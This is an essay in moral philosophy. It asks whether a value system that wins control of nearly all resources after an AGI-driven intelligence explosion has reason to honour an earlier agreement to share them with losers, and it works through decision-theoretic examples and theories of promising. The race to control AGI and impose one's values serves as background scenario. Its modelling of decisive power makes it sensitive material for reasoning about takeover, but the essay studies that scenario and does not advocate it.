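# Whether a value system that has won has reason to keep an earlier agreement to share

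## What was agreed, what winning changes, and how to judge the winner's reasons

Groups with different values often compete for the same resources, and sometimes none of them can tell which will win. They can then agree that whichever group wins will give the others a share of what it comes to control. But by the time the share is due, the winner may be so powerful that nobody can force it to hand the share over. The question is whether it still has a reason to keep the agreement.

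A value system is a set of values that an agent or group acts on when deciding how to use resources. Saying that a value system signs, wins or shares resources is shorthand for the people or institutions acting on it doing so. A division is an agreement, made before anyone knows the outcome, on what share each value system will get no matter which one wins. The winner is the value system that gains control of nearly all resources, and a loser is one that can no longer enforce its share. A winner reneges if it withholds the promised share.

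Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes two such rivals. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitat has to go. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values on everything within reach. Each has a 50% chance. If total victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat 0, fighting on has an expected value of 50. But suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists care about least. Tomasik guesses that each side might then get about 60 for certain, which is more than the expected 50 from fighting.

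### The running example

Tomasik's figure of 60 is an illustrative guess. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a case where the gain can be calculated. Its parties are the United States and China just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The arithmetic doesn't depend on their being states, so they can stand for two value systems, A and B.

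Each side holds 10 units of resources today. If they don't divide the resources, one will gain a decisive lead and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both know they are equally likely to win. Each values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so 1 unit is worth 0, 10 are worth 1, 100 are worth 2, and 10,000 are worth 4. Each additional unit therefore adds less value than the one before.

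The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.0 to each side. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2.0, so A and B should each be indifferent between the two. An even split would guarantee each of them 5,000 units, which is worth 3.70, the logarithm of 5,000. A side would need a 92.5% chance of winning for fighting to be worth as much.

This gain comes from moving resources out of the outcome in which A has plenty and into the outcome in which A has almost nothing. That makes a large difference on a logarithmic scale, because the first 5,000 units take a side from nearly nothing to 3.70, and the next 5,000 add only 0.30. The split creates no resources, and the gamble actually yields slightly more on average, at 5,000.5 units a side compared with 5,000.

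Whether sharing is better than gambling on winning everything depends on how value rises with resources. If values are linear, so that every unit of resources counts the same, an even split of one uniform resource is worth the same as an even chance at all of it. Parties with linear values can still gain by trading if they want different things (one might need planets for their iron and the other stars for their energy). But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that these gains are likely to be small, because the best use of a resource on one linear view is seldom close to the best use on another. If value rises with the square of resources, Tomasik points out, half a chance at everything is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. Other values are satiable, meaning that resources stop counting after some amount. An egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself needs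 just a tiny share of the total, so a guaranteed split may serve her far better than her own chance of winning.

### Why the gain depends on ignorance

Both sides gain from the division because neither knows who will win. Forethought measures this gain by taking the guaranteed amount each side would accept in place of the gamble and subtracting both amounts from the 10,000 units. The remainder is the surplus, which the two sides can split so that both do better than they would by gambling.

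| A's chance of winning | Guaranteed units A would accept | Guaranteed units B would accept | Surplus, as a share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

As A's chance of winning rises, the surplus shrinks because the least A will accept rises by much more than the least B will accept falls. Every ten percentage points added to A's chance multiply A's minimum by about 2.5 and divide B's by the same factor. But B's minimum is only 100 units at even odds and cannot go below 1, so its fall frees up very little. At even odds, both sides would accept any split that gives each at least 1% of the total. When A's chance is 99%, A will insist on at least 91% of the total. Both sides would accept an even split only while A's chance is between about 8% and 92%.

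Waiting therefore lowers the expected surplus, even if one side hopes its odds will improve. Suppose A's chance is 80%, and news due tomorrow will move it to 70% or 90% with equal likelihood. Today's surplus is about 8,409 units. Tomorrow's will be either 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685. Forethought shows that this holds from any starting point in the model, provided that both sides share the same information and reason well about it, because news that shrinks the surplus always shrinks it by more than equally likely good news would increase it.

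This process ends when A wins. A's chance of winning is then 100%, and it would accept nothing less than the 10,000 units it already has. If the two sides had not already signed an agreement to share, they could no longer reach one.

### What changes when one side wins

But A and B did sign, and signing was right for both ex ante, that is, given what they knew before the outcome. Ex post, taking the outcome into account, A would have done better without the division.

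Forethought separates two complaints that a party in A's position might make. The first is regret about how things turned out. Such regret is normal in any wager or insurance contract, because both parties know when they sign that one of them will later wish they had not. The second is that the party's reasoning was bad even given what it could have known, as when someone sells a claim to future resources without understanding what those resources could do. A winner may have grounds for voiding the agreement if it made this second kind of mistake, but not merely because it won.

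This does not settle the matter in the loser's favour, because even if it was wise to sign the agreement, it takes a separate argument to show that it is wise to keep it after winning. A householder whose house never burns down has no complaint against the insurer, but has usually paid the premium by then. Under an agreement to share, the winner has to hand over the loser's share only after learning that it has won and no longer needs the agreement's protection.

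Winning removes uncertainty and also the threat of enforcement. An insurer that learns of a fire knows it has lost the bet, but it pays because a court would otherwise make it pay. No court has that power over states, which keep many of their agreements partly because they fear sanctions and a bad reputation. Forethought points out that such threats stop mattering to a power that can gain a decisive advantage by breaking its word. Tomasik has the same worry about a faction that controls everything and faces no opposition. Some proposed devices would hold a winner to its terms anyway, but the hard case is one in which nobody built them or they have failed, and the winner has nothing to gain or fear from the loser.

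### By whose standard

In the running example, the loser goes from 0 to 3.70 on its own scale if the winner shares as agreed. That gain gives the winner a reason to share only if the winner's own values give some weight to the loser getting what it wants, though an impartial onlooker might think the gain is reason enough.

Judging a choice by the winner's own lights means judging it by the winner's values, not the loser's or an onlooker's. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) takes the same approach to exchanges that are possible because people hold different moral views. It first measures the gains by each party's own view, and leaves for later whether the correct moral theory would approve. The philosopher Bernard Williams held a stronger thesis about reasons in general. According to *Internal and external reasons* (Harrison and Craig, 1998), he thought that the requirements of justice give me a reason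 to act only if I happen to want to be just. Many philosophers disagree, and we don't need to side with Williams here. Someone who believes that justice binds everybody can still ask what a particular winner has reason to do given its values, and will have to ask this to persuade that winner or predict what it will do.

A winner judged by its own values need not be selfish, since those values may include honesty or the welfare of strangers. It can also be wrong about what its values imply, so its first opinion is not final.

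Much then depends on how those values assess acts. Consequentialists judge acts by the goodness of consequences, but they differ over which consequences count. Act-consequentialism holds that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have produced more good, while rule-consequentialism holds that it is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Ord remarks in a footnote that where nothing enforces a deal and no reputation is at stake, most forms of consequentialism would make it *wrong* for a consequentialist to carry out their side. He gives no separate argument, but the claim follows almost directly for an act-consequentialist who can do more good with the resources than the loser would. A rule-consequentialist has at least a partial reply, since the best set of rules plausibly includes "keep your promises".

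The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains that hardly any act-consequentialists recommend calculating the consequences of every choice. People lack the information, calculating takes time, they make mistakes in their own favour, and others may stop trusting anyone known to decide this way. So most act-consequentialists advise people to follow ordinary rules, including keeping promises, while holding that an act's consequences are still what make it wrong. An act-consequentialist winner might therefore keep the agreement to share out of a habit it has good reason to have, yet be acting wrongly by its own standard in doing so.

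### Three questions about the winner

That possibility shows why "does the winner have reason to pay?" is too loose a question. It runs together three questions with different answers.

A pro tanto reason is a consideration that favours an act without necessarily settling what to do. *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) uses the example of a joke, where the fact that it is funny is a reason to tell it and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. The winner's promise might give it a reason of this kind to share. Showing that the winner has some reason to share does not yet show that it should.

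Does that reason outweigh the reasons against sharing? If it does, the winner ought to share, all things considered. If the reasons against are weightier, it ought not to. If neither side outweighs the other, the winner may share but need not. The amount matters here in a way it does not for the first question, because a reason strong enough to justify handing over one unit may be far too weak to justify handing over 5,000.

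Whether the winner will in fact share depends on what moves people. The reasons for which someone does something can differ from the reasons that favour doing it. For example, a finance minister might bring in a sound tax on sugar because it will enrich a relative. Similarly, a winner could have an overwhelming reason to share and refuse out of greed, or have no good reason to share and do so because an official never thought to stop the transfer.

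This last question matters most to anyone deciding whether to sign. In the running example, suppose both sides think the winner will hand over the agreed share with probability *q*, whoever wins, and that a winner who reneges leaves the loser with its 1 unit. The division is then worth 2.0 + 1.70*q* to each side. At *q* = 0 it is worth the same as no agreement. At *q* = 0.5 it is worth 2.85, the same as a guaranteed 700 units or so, which is seven times what the gamble is worth without an agreement. An unreliable promise can therefore be well worth having, provided that signing does neither side any harm and neither lowers its guard because of it.

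### Where a reason to pay could lie

A reason to share might lie in the act itself. Sharing keeps a promise, and a winner whose values include fidelity or honesty may care about that whatever follows. A proposed reason is of this kind if it would still hold even if nobody ever learned that the winner had shared and sharing had no later effects.

The winner's reason to pay might instead lie in the payment's future effects. Others may decide whether to deal with the winner based on how it treats the loser, and the winner's own members may judge whether they can trust its promises to them. These reasons are the easiest for an act-consequentialist to accept, but total victory also removes them most easily, because they depend on someone who can still respond.

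The remaining possible source of a reason to pay is the policy, disposition or rule behind the payment. "Pay if you win" was a better policy for A than "keep everything if you win", as long as B's willingness to pay depended on A's. A winner might also pay because it is the kind of agent that keeps its agreements, or because the best general rules require it.

The figures of 3.70 and 2.0 belong only in this section. The difference between them, 1.70, is what the division was worth to A before the outcome was known. It was an average over two outcomes, and most of what made it attractive lay in the outcome where A lost. That outcome did not happen, and A cannot gain any part of it by sharing now. The ex ante gain can count in favour of sharing only if a policy's merits before the outcome can give an agent reason to follow it afterwards, which an act-consequentialist denies. The following sections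 test these possible reasons in turn, beginning with the case for keeping everything.

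## Why maximizing and totalizing value systems seem free to break the agreement

When the agreement falls due, A holds 10,000 units and owes 5,000 of them to B. Suppose A is an act-consequentialist. It can then argue for keeping everything:

1. Only outcomes count, and an act is wrong if some alternative would have a better outcome.
2. By A's lights, B's use of the 5,000 units is worth less than A's own use of them.
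3. Paying B has no further good effects that would make up the difference.
4. So paying has a worse outcome than keeping everything, and paying is wrong.

A's argument is stronger than the plea of someone who finds a promise too burdensome to keep, since that person admits a duty and asks to be released from it. If A's argument works, A has no duty to share, and an official who sends B its share is wasting 5,000 units.

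Ord makes essentially this argument when he remarks on consequentialists and unenforced deals in a discussion of trust between people with different moral views. He infers that consequentialists depend on enforcement and reputation more than followers of other moral theories do. Most consequentialists don't mind who brings about a good outcome, so they are keen to trade with anybody. But someone who thinks breaking a promise is never permissible is a safer partner, because others can expect her to follow through.

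### What paying would cost

How much A loses by giving B the agreed share depends on A's values. The table compares four kinds of winner, including the logarithmic one from the running example. The last winner has a totalizing view, meaning a value system that claims authority over everything and treats rival uses of resources as worthless or bad. For this winner, each unit held by B is half as bad as a unit held by A is good.

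| A's values | Before the outcome: gamble | Before the outcome: even split | After winning: keep everything | After winning: pay half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (logarithmic) | 2.00 | 3.70 | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| Linear | 5,000.5 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Satiable at 1,000 units | 500.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear, with rival use at −0.5 a unit | about 2,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 2,500 |

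(Each row has its own scale, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The last row ignores the trifling harm B could do with its one remaining unit.)

A winner with logarithmic values loses 0.30 by keeping the agreement, or 7.5% of the value it could have had. If it had promised B only a tenth of the total, it would lose about 0.05, and if it had promised a hundredth, about 0.004. These losses are small, but an act-consequentialist with no offsetting benefit should still refuse to accept them.

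The satiable winner loses nothing by giving B 5,000 units, because it can use only 1,000 itself and B's share comes out of the surplus. The second premise of the argument therefore fails. A still needs a reason to share, but caring even slightly about B's welfare or about keeping its word would be enough.

If A's values are linear, a pure split was worth slightly less to it than the gamble. A linear system therefore needs some other benefit to sign an agreement, most obviously avoiding a wasteful fight. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon's observation that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating to fighting, and should settle on shares that roughly match their chances of winning.

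Suppose a contest between A and B would destroy 20% of the 10,000 units of resources. The winner would get 8,000, so the gamble would be worth about 4,000 to each side, and both would do better with a guaranteed 5,000. They sign an agreement to share, and neither attacks the other. A wins anyway, perhaps because its economy grew faster, and all 10,000 units survive. A now has the 2,000 units that peace saved, and giving B its share would not save any more.

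The same reasoning can lead a hostile system to sign. If each side values a unit used by its rival at −0.5, the destructive contest is worth about 2,000 to each and the split 2,500. The gain from signing is half what it was for an indifferent system, because some of the resources that peace saves go to uses this system thinks bad. At −1 a unit, a system dislikes its rival's projects as much as it values its own, so the contest and the split are both worth roughly zero and it has no reason to sign even to prevent waste. At −0.5 it has reason to sign, but if it wins, reneging is worth 7,500 units to it, compared with 5,000 for a winner that is indifferent to B.

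A winner may see little value in how the losers would use resources, even when their values are similar. If A thought B's use was 95% as good as its own, handing over B's share would leave A only 250 units worse off, but similar values don't guarantee such close agreement. Forethought gives the example of two people who agree that spiritual worship matters a great deal but disagree about which deity to worship. Even two classical utilitarians, who both think that only pleasure and suffering matter, might disagree about which experiences are best and which sorts of minds produce them most efficiently. If they had the technology to build exactly what they wanted, each could regard the other's half of the universe as mostly wasted.

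### The ordinary reasons for keeping promises

Act-consequentialists can give reasons for keeping promises, which *Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman 2020) surveys. A person who receives a promise comes to expect something, takes comfort in expecting it, and often plans around it. Keeping promises also helps maintain a practice that makes cooperation possible. The third premise of A's argument is true only if these reasons carry little weight once A has won.

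Some of these benefits came before the outcome and don't depend on what A does next, such as any security B's members felt because they knew they had insurance. B's reliance on the agreement is more serious, because B may have passed up a chance to arm itself or hide resources, and its members will now suffer as a result. If A is a utilitarian, their suffering counts as much as anyone's.

That could be a reason for a large transfer. But A would base its size on what B's members need, and would owe them most of it even without an agreement. The agreement adds only the harm that breaking it would do, by disappointing B's members and upsetting plans they had based on it. A linear winner would hand over the full share only if this harm, plus the good B would do with the resources, exceeded the good A could do with 5,000 units.

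A promise can change which option is best when the alternatives are close in value. *A plethora of promises* (Cholbi 2013) gives the example of someone who could do slightly more good by giving to one charity but has promised the money to another. The promise may make giving to the promised charity better overall. But 10,000 units and 5,000 are not close. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, whom Liberman quotes, recommended a habit of keeping promises except where there is "a clear disutility" that outweighs the benefits of keeping them, and giving up half of all resources looks like such a case.

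The best act-consequentialist reply is that A shouldn't trust its own calculations, because the conclusion that morality forbids sharing is very convenient for the winner. The legal scholar P. S. Atiyah thought that this kind of uncertainty makes a rule of promise-keeping almost conclusive in a wide range of cases, even on utilitarian grounds. It ought to make A check carefully whether anybody is still watching and whether B can really do nothing. It is a weaker reason for A to doubt that sharing would lose value, because A's estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous amount rather than a small margin.

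A good habit might still lead A to share, but that wouldn't make sharing right. Liberman reports a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which John promises his dying grandfather that he will return a stolen statue to an abandoned temple. On the way, a merchant offers him money for it, and selling would do more good. Norcross accepts that we wouldn't blame John for returning the statue, but thinks that selling it is the right act. B is in much the same position as the grandfather, except that B is still alive and can be disappointed.

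### Whether act-utilitarians can make agreements at all

Some philosophers have thought that act-utilitarians could never have made a worthwhile agreement to begin with. D. H. Hodgson argued this in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). His act-utilitarians are act-consequentialists who measure outcomes by total welfare. They are all perfectly rational and know this about one another.

Suppose Smith and Jones are perfect act-utilitarians, and Smith promises Jones to do something that is worth doing only if Jones expects it. As Piper reconstructs Hodgson's argument in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, Smith will do it only if it has the best consequences, and so only if Jones expects it. But Jones will expect it only if he believes that Smith will do it. Because this is circular, saying "I promise" gives Smith no new reason to act and Jones no new reason to expect him to. If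 Hodgson is right, a society of perfect act-utilitarians would lose the benefits of promising and truth-telling altogether.

Peped's *Summary* (2015) of the debate points out that this would show at most that people who always applied act-utilitarianism would do worse by the theory's own standard. It wouldn't show that the theory is false.

Hodgson's critics mostly tried to break the circle. David Lewis answered him in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that the people in his example could reason only from the facts he stipulated. Real people know much more, including what others have done before.

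In a reply also from 1972, Singer treats a promise as a kind of truthful prediction. An act-utilitarian who promises to do something tells her listener that she expects to do it, and that she will unless doing it would have worse consequences than not doing it, including the effects of letting him down. Singer adds that the value of the practice of promising gives her a further reason to keep her word. Peped objects that a listener can't rely on such a prediction as he could on an ordinary promise. The further reason also looks weak, since one broken promise does little damage to the practice. Hodgson's answer to this appeal to the practice was that people who trained themselves to keep promises even when breaking them was better would have partly given up act-utilitarianism.

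Allan Gibbard treated the problem as one of coordination, first in a 1971 dissertation and again in *Act-Utilitarian Agreements* (1978). Two act-utilitarians who have agreed to play tennis each have good reason to go to the courts if each expects the other to be there. If they meet there once, even by luck, they have grounds to expect to meet there again. But their agreement singles out the courts only if people already take agreements as evidence of what others will do, and Hodgson wanted to know how that could begin.

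Liberman thinks the critics have seriously weakened Hodgson's argument, and that an established convention of promising is enough to get out of the circle. That seems right, because people already have such a convention when they make agreements.

It doesn't help B much, though. In the tennis case each player wants to be where the other is, so a stable expectation is all they need. After A has won, A does better by withholding the share even if B fully expects to receive it, unless avoiding B's disappointment is worth more to A than the share. On Singer's reading, a linear winner promises only to hand over the share unless keeping it is better, and keeping it will be better. Each side can work this out about the other before signing.

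So if the two have logarithmic values and no concern for each other's welfare, each will foresee that the other would renege, and they will lose the whole gain from a sharing agreement that both want. This result is embarrassing for act-consequentialists and gives them good reason to look for ways to bind themselves. But once A has won, sharing with B wouldn't undo that loss.

### Which premise does the work

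Maximizing, the idea that one should always do what is best, doesn't by itself require anyone to renege, though people who dislike the conclusion often blame it. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, examines how David Lewis could hold that rational agents maximize expected value while also writing that consequentialism is "all wrong as everyday ethics." Lewis thought of morality in terms of honour, loyalty and particular affections. An agent can maximize a quantity that gives heavy weight to loyalty, and if A is such an agent, it might maximize that quantity by sharing with B as agreed.

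Giving up maximizing wouldn't guarantee B its share either. A satisficing consequentialist thinks an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough. If 5,000 units are good enough, such a winner may share, but it may also keep all 10,000. Norcross prefers a version of consequentialism on which acts are only better or worse, and none is required. On that view, A does nothing forbidden by sharing, but it still does the worse thing.

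Impartiality between agents is a more promising explanation. On most consequentialist views, value is agent-neutral, meaning that everyone has the same goals and it doesn't matter who achieves them. The fact that it was A who made a promise to B then has no weight of its own. Liberman describes an alternative by the philosopher Michael Smith, in which part of what is valuable for an agent is meeting the expectations it has knowingly raised in others. A winner who accepted this would have a reason to share with B that doesn't apply to anyone else.

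Many philosophers think that a theory like Smith's is no longer consequentialism, while Nolan considers this mainly a question of terminology. The label makes no difference to B. But partiality can also favor breaking the agreement. An egoist, who is as partial as anyone can be, has every reason to keep all 10,000 units if their values are linear.

The winner may still have a reason to share if promise-keeping is on its list of goods. Cholbi says that utilitarians can't appeal to inherent value in fidelity, because on their view a promise binds only if keeping it maximizes well-being. A consequentialist who also values things other than well-being could. Philip Pettit has suggested in passing that promise-keeping might be good in itself, so that it would count as part of the outcome along with everything the act causes. Then if A shared the resources as agreed, that would add some good to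 the outcome even if B used them badly and nobody ever heard that A had kept the agreement.

Peter Railton objects that consequentialists are supposed to explain what is morally right by appeal to goods that aren't already moral, such as pleasure and friendship. Keeping a promise seems good only because it expresses loyalty or integrity, so counting it among these goods assumes part of what the theory was meant to explain. Liberman suggests that a consequentialist could reject this picture of the theory, or could trace the value of promise-keeping to something less moral, such as trust between strangers. The second option is risky for B, because A's reason to share would then be only as strong as the prospects for trust, which may be poor after a total victory.

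The objection matters more to someone defending consequentialism as a theory than to someone predicting what A will do, because a real value system can care about keeping promises without having a tidy explanation for it. It is harder to say whether A would care enough. To keep the agreement, a linear winner has to value keeping this one promise at more than half of everything it could otherwise achieve. For a hostile winner the threshold is three quarters, and for a logarithmic one it is 7.5%, which a sincere commitment to honesty might well reach. The larger the share it promised, the more the winner must value its word, unless breaking a large promise is correspondingly worse than breaking a small one.

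There is also a loophole. Pettit thinks consequentialists are committed to *promoting* whatever they value, which means bringing about as much of it as possible. Other people *honour* a value by living up to it themselves, even at the cost of there being less of it in the world. A winner who merely wanted to promote promise-keeping could break its word to B and spend the 5,000 units encouraging millions of other people to make promises and keep them. B needs a winner that honours the promise it made. (W. D. Ross thought that all of us have such a duty, quite apart from the duty to do good, and his case for it belongs with the question of whether the promise still binds.)

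The remaining possible explanation is unlimited scope. The satiable winner in the table would lose nothing by handing over the agreed share, even if it thought only outcomes count and had no interest in fidelity. A is tempted to renege because it has a use for every unit, and the temptation is greater if A also thinks it has a responsibility to stop others from using resources badly. So an act-consequentialist has a duty to renege only if its values have no stopping point short of everything and give too little weight to keeping its word. Maximizing requires reneging when combined with these values, but would require a different choice if the values were different.

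### Breaking faith with heretics

Value systems that aren't consequentialist can also be dangerous to sign an agreement with, because a view can condemn promise-breaking in general and still allow a winner to break its promises to certain kinds of losers. Nolan notes that under 24% of the philosophers in the target group of a 2009 survey accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, and the share is presumably no higher in armies and churches.

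The best-known example is the doctrine that faith need not be kept with heretics. In 1414 the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus went to the Council of Constance, a general council of the Catholic Church, with a safe-conduct from Sigismund, the future Holy Roman Emperor. The council imprisoned Hus and condemned him as a heretic, and in July 1415 the secular authorities burned him. That September the council decreed that no prince's safe-conduct could stop a church court from trying and punishing a heretic, and that a prince who had done what he could to keep his word owed nothing more. In the following century, the Spanish canon lawyer Jacobus Simancas held that Catholics should not keep faith with heretics at all, as part of the penalty for heresy.

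The decree at Constance rested on authority, since Sigismund couldn't promise away a power that belonged to the Church. Simancas thought that heretics had forfeited any claim to fair dealing. Neither argument depends on adding up consequences, and a totalizing winner could adapt either to an agreement about resources. It could say that the universe was never its to give away, or that nobody can owe anything to the enemies of the truth. Both arguments would apply even if the winner had to give up very little, so B couldn't persuade it to keep the agreement by accepting a smaller share. In that one way, they are more worrying for B than the consequentialist argument.

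But many Catholic writers rejected the doctrine. They could cite Augustine, who had told the Roman commander Boniface that people must keep their promises even to an enemy in wartime. Johannes Molanus, a theologian at Louvain, published a book in 1584 whose Latin title means "On keeping faith with heretics," and the Jesuit Martin Becanus defended the same duty early in the next century. In the late 1780s, at the request of the British prime minister William Pitt, English Catholics asked six Catholic universities whether their religion permitted anyone to break faith with heretics, and all six replied that it didn't.

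These writers still believed that their own religion was true and that heretics were wrong about the most important things. But they denied that the duty to keep a promise depends on the merits of the person who received it. So B needs to know not only that A claims the whole truth and despises B's values, but also whether A thinks it can owe anything to people it despises, and what A's own authorities have said about promises to them.

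Lewis (1989), in *Mill and Milquetoast*, considers an Inquisitor who is a utilitarian with badly mistaken opinions about what maximizes utility. Lewis doesn't expect to persuade him by argument, and recommends fighting first. If the Inquisitor's enemies make sure that persecution will fail, even he will agree that it would be useless harm, which gives him a reason to stop. This is good advice for dealing with an Inquisitor who can still lose, but one who has already won can expect his persecutions to succeed, so he doesn't have that reason to stop.

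### A winner that might be wrong

So far A has been sure of its own values. Forethought argues that someone who is morally uncertain should, from an impartial perspective, probably prefer a morally diverse future to one devoted entirely to a single value system, because different systems could then trade with one another. By this reasoning, if A is uncertain, it might share with B in case B turns out to be right.

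Whether the reply works depends again on how value rises with resources. Suppose A assigns probability *c* to B's values being correct and its own mistaken, and resources are valuable only in the hands of whoever is correct. (This puts both views on one scale, which is a large assumption.) If value is linear, keeping everything is worth 10,000 × (1 − *c*), while giving B half is worth 5,000 whoever is right. A should share only if *c* is above 50%, but then A would think B's values more likely to be correct than its own and would have reason to question why it still holds them.

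If value is logarithmic, keeping everything is worth 4 × (1 − *c*) and paying half is worth 3.70, so A does better by paying if *c* is above about 7.5%. The same calculation made the agreement attractive before the outcome, when a side needed a 92.5% chance of winning to prefer a fight. Here the doubt is about who is right instead of who will win, so it can remain after a victory.

This is B's best reply so far, but A has more options than giving half or nothing. If *c* is 10%, keeping everything is worth 3.60, giving the agreed half is worth 3.70, and giving just 1,000 units is worth 3.86. In this model the best share to give B always equals *c*, so A should give 10% if it thinks there is a 10% chance that B is right. A's doubts therefore support a gift, but the size of that gift doesn't depend on the agreement. They would equally support a gift to a third value system that was never part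 of the agreement, if A found it more plausible than B's.

A could also keep the resources while it investigates and share them later if B's values hold up, which would sacrifice less than giving them away for good. But Forethought doubts that people who start from different values will converge even after long reflection with superintelligent help, because they may also disagree about how to reflect. A's investigation might therefore lead it back to its own values whether or not they are right. If so, giving B control of resources is a better hedge than keeping them and planning to reconsider.

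This assumes that A wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought contrasts this with wanting a particular thing that one happens to believe is best. Someone with the second motive wouldn't change course on learning that something else was better. If A wants temples to its own god in every galaxy, and would still want them if it learned that B was right, then its doubts give it no reason to hedge.

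## Checking whether the promise itself still binds

Most people who keep a promise do so because they made it, without working out whether keeping it will have the best results. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, took this as a clue that having made a promise is itself a reason to keep it. If he was right, outcomes aren't all that counts, so the first premise of A's argument for keeping everything is false.

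Ross called promise-keeping a *prima facie* duty, meaning that it would be one's actual duty if nothing else about the act mattered morally. Other such duties include repairing wrongs, returning favours and doing good, and any of them can outweigh another.

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind, and the explanation affects whether the obligation can survive B's defeat. In *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) describes the main division, between many philosophers who think that breaking a promise violates the rules of a social practice and others who think that it directly wrongs the person whose expectations are disappointed. Another group traces the obligation to people's power to bind themselves.

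### A useful practice

In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise* of 1739–40, Hume imagines two farmers. One has corn that is ripe today, and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if the second helped the first today and the first helped the second tomorrow, but neither cares about the other or expects gratitude, so they work alone and lose their harvests. Hume thought people invented promises to solve problems like this. Anyone who says "I promise" accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he breaks his word. Self-interest is therefore the first motive for keeping promises, and moral approval comes later, once people see how much everyone gains from the practice.

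A is like Hume's farmer who has already brought in his corn, except that the farmer will need help again next year and A may never need anything from B. If A has no self-interested reason to keep its promise, moral approval is the only reason left.

Hume, in *Of Justice*, gives B little hope of that. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says we ought to treat them gently out of humanity, but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no right to property. This describes a powerless loser almost exactly, so by Hume's reasoning A should be kind to B's members but needn't give them 5,000 units.

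B could answer that Hume's creatures were always weak, whereas A and B were equals when they made their agreement. The difference is real, but Hume thought that the obligations of justice lapse wherever justice has become useless, and he made no exception for obligations that began between equals. He did notice how easily powerful people come to see others as such creatures. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in that position over them and to throw off justice and even humanity.

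John Rawls offered a different kind of practice theory in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that he distinguished rules of thumb from rules that define a practice, such as the rules of baseball, without which nobody could hit a home run. A batter who has struck out can't stay at the plate just because that would be better for everyone. Rawls thought that someone who has made a promise similarly can't defend breaking it simply by saying that doing so was best on the whole, because the point of promising is to give up the option of deciding that way. Utilitarian reasons can justify having the practice even if the people taking part in it can't use those reasons to justify breaking a promise.

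A might understand all this and still ask why it should keep taking part. Rawls's later principle of fairness, from 1971, suggests an answer. It requires people to do their part in a just institution if they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. A accepted B's promise as insurance against losing, and perhaps got peace as well, and winning doesn't change the fact that it received these benefits.

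So what has to survive the victory depends on the version of the theory. For Hume, promising has to remain useful in dealings between A and B, and it probably won't. On Rawls's principle of fairness, it may be enough that A benefited from the practice while it existed. If A is a civilization whose members make promises to one another every day, the practice is still alive, and A's members would need some reason why its rules should exclude B. (Which rules the best moral code would contain is a further question, and one for rule-consequentialists.)

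Both versions seem to misidentify the victim, an objection Scanlon raised in 1990. If breaking a promise is wrong because of what it does to the practice of promising, then A chiefly wrongs the people who still rely on that practice. After a total victory, those people might be A's own members. But surely they could not forgive the debt by a vote, since A owes it to B.

### An assurance given to the loser

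Scanlon's own theory centres on the promisee, the person who receives the promise. Under his Principle F, roughly, A must give B its share if A intentionally led B to expect it, knew that B wanted to be assured of getting it, meant to provide that assurance, and had good reason to think B was assured. A and B must also both know that these conditions hold, and each must know that the other knows. The duty then holds unless B agrees otherwise or A has some special justification.

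These conditions concern what happened when the two sides signed, so A's later strength doesn't affect them. They also don't require B to have acted on the promise. Scanlon thinks that people can want assurance for its own sake, even when they could do nothing to prepare for disappointment. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, and thinks that breaking it wrongs the promisee only if some loss results.

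B can claim much less if A only has to undo the harm of B's relying on the agreement than if A has to keep it. Without the agreement, B would have taken a gamble that it valued no more than a guaranteed 100 units, and it might have lost and been left with 1. To restore B to that position, A would have to give it about 100 units at most, compared with 5,000 to keep the promise.

Principle F has trouble explaining what the winner owes a loser who never believed the promise. In the running example, B could have good reason to sign even if it thought there was only a 50% chance that the winner would share. But B would then have had little assurance, and A may have known that. Scanlon discusses a similar case, in which someone accepts a spendthrift friend's promise to repay a loan only to avoid humiliating him. If there is no assurance, a defender of the theory has to find another source for the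 obligation or deny that it exists. Denying it would have the odd result that the less trustworthy A looked when it signed, the less it would owe after winning.

Utilitarians can borrow Principle F, since people who feel assured are happier and can plan better. Cholbi objects that if assurance is valuable enough to explain why we must keep promises, it should often mean that we must *make* them too. Suppose Cecilia, a reluctant town councillor, ought to run for mayor to keep out a corrupt rival. Promising to run would calm her supporters and strengthen her own resolve, so a utilitarian should conclude that she also has a duty to promise. Yet we normally think people are free to decide whether to promise. Cholbi concludes that utilitarians must either accept a huge number of duties to make promises or give up the assurance theory, and with it their only plausible explanation of why promises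 bind.

Some utilitarians will accept the extra duties, which don't look so strange in this case. If signing would prevent a war, perhaps A did have a duty to sign. Cholbi also considers a consequentialist who values promise-keeping in itself, and points out that this view might require even more promises, since every promise made and kept would add to the good.

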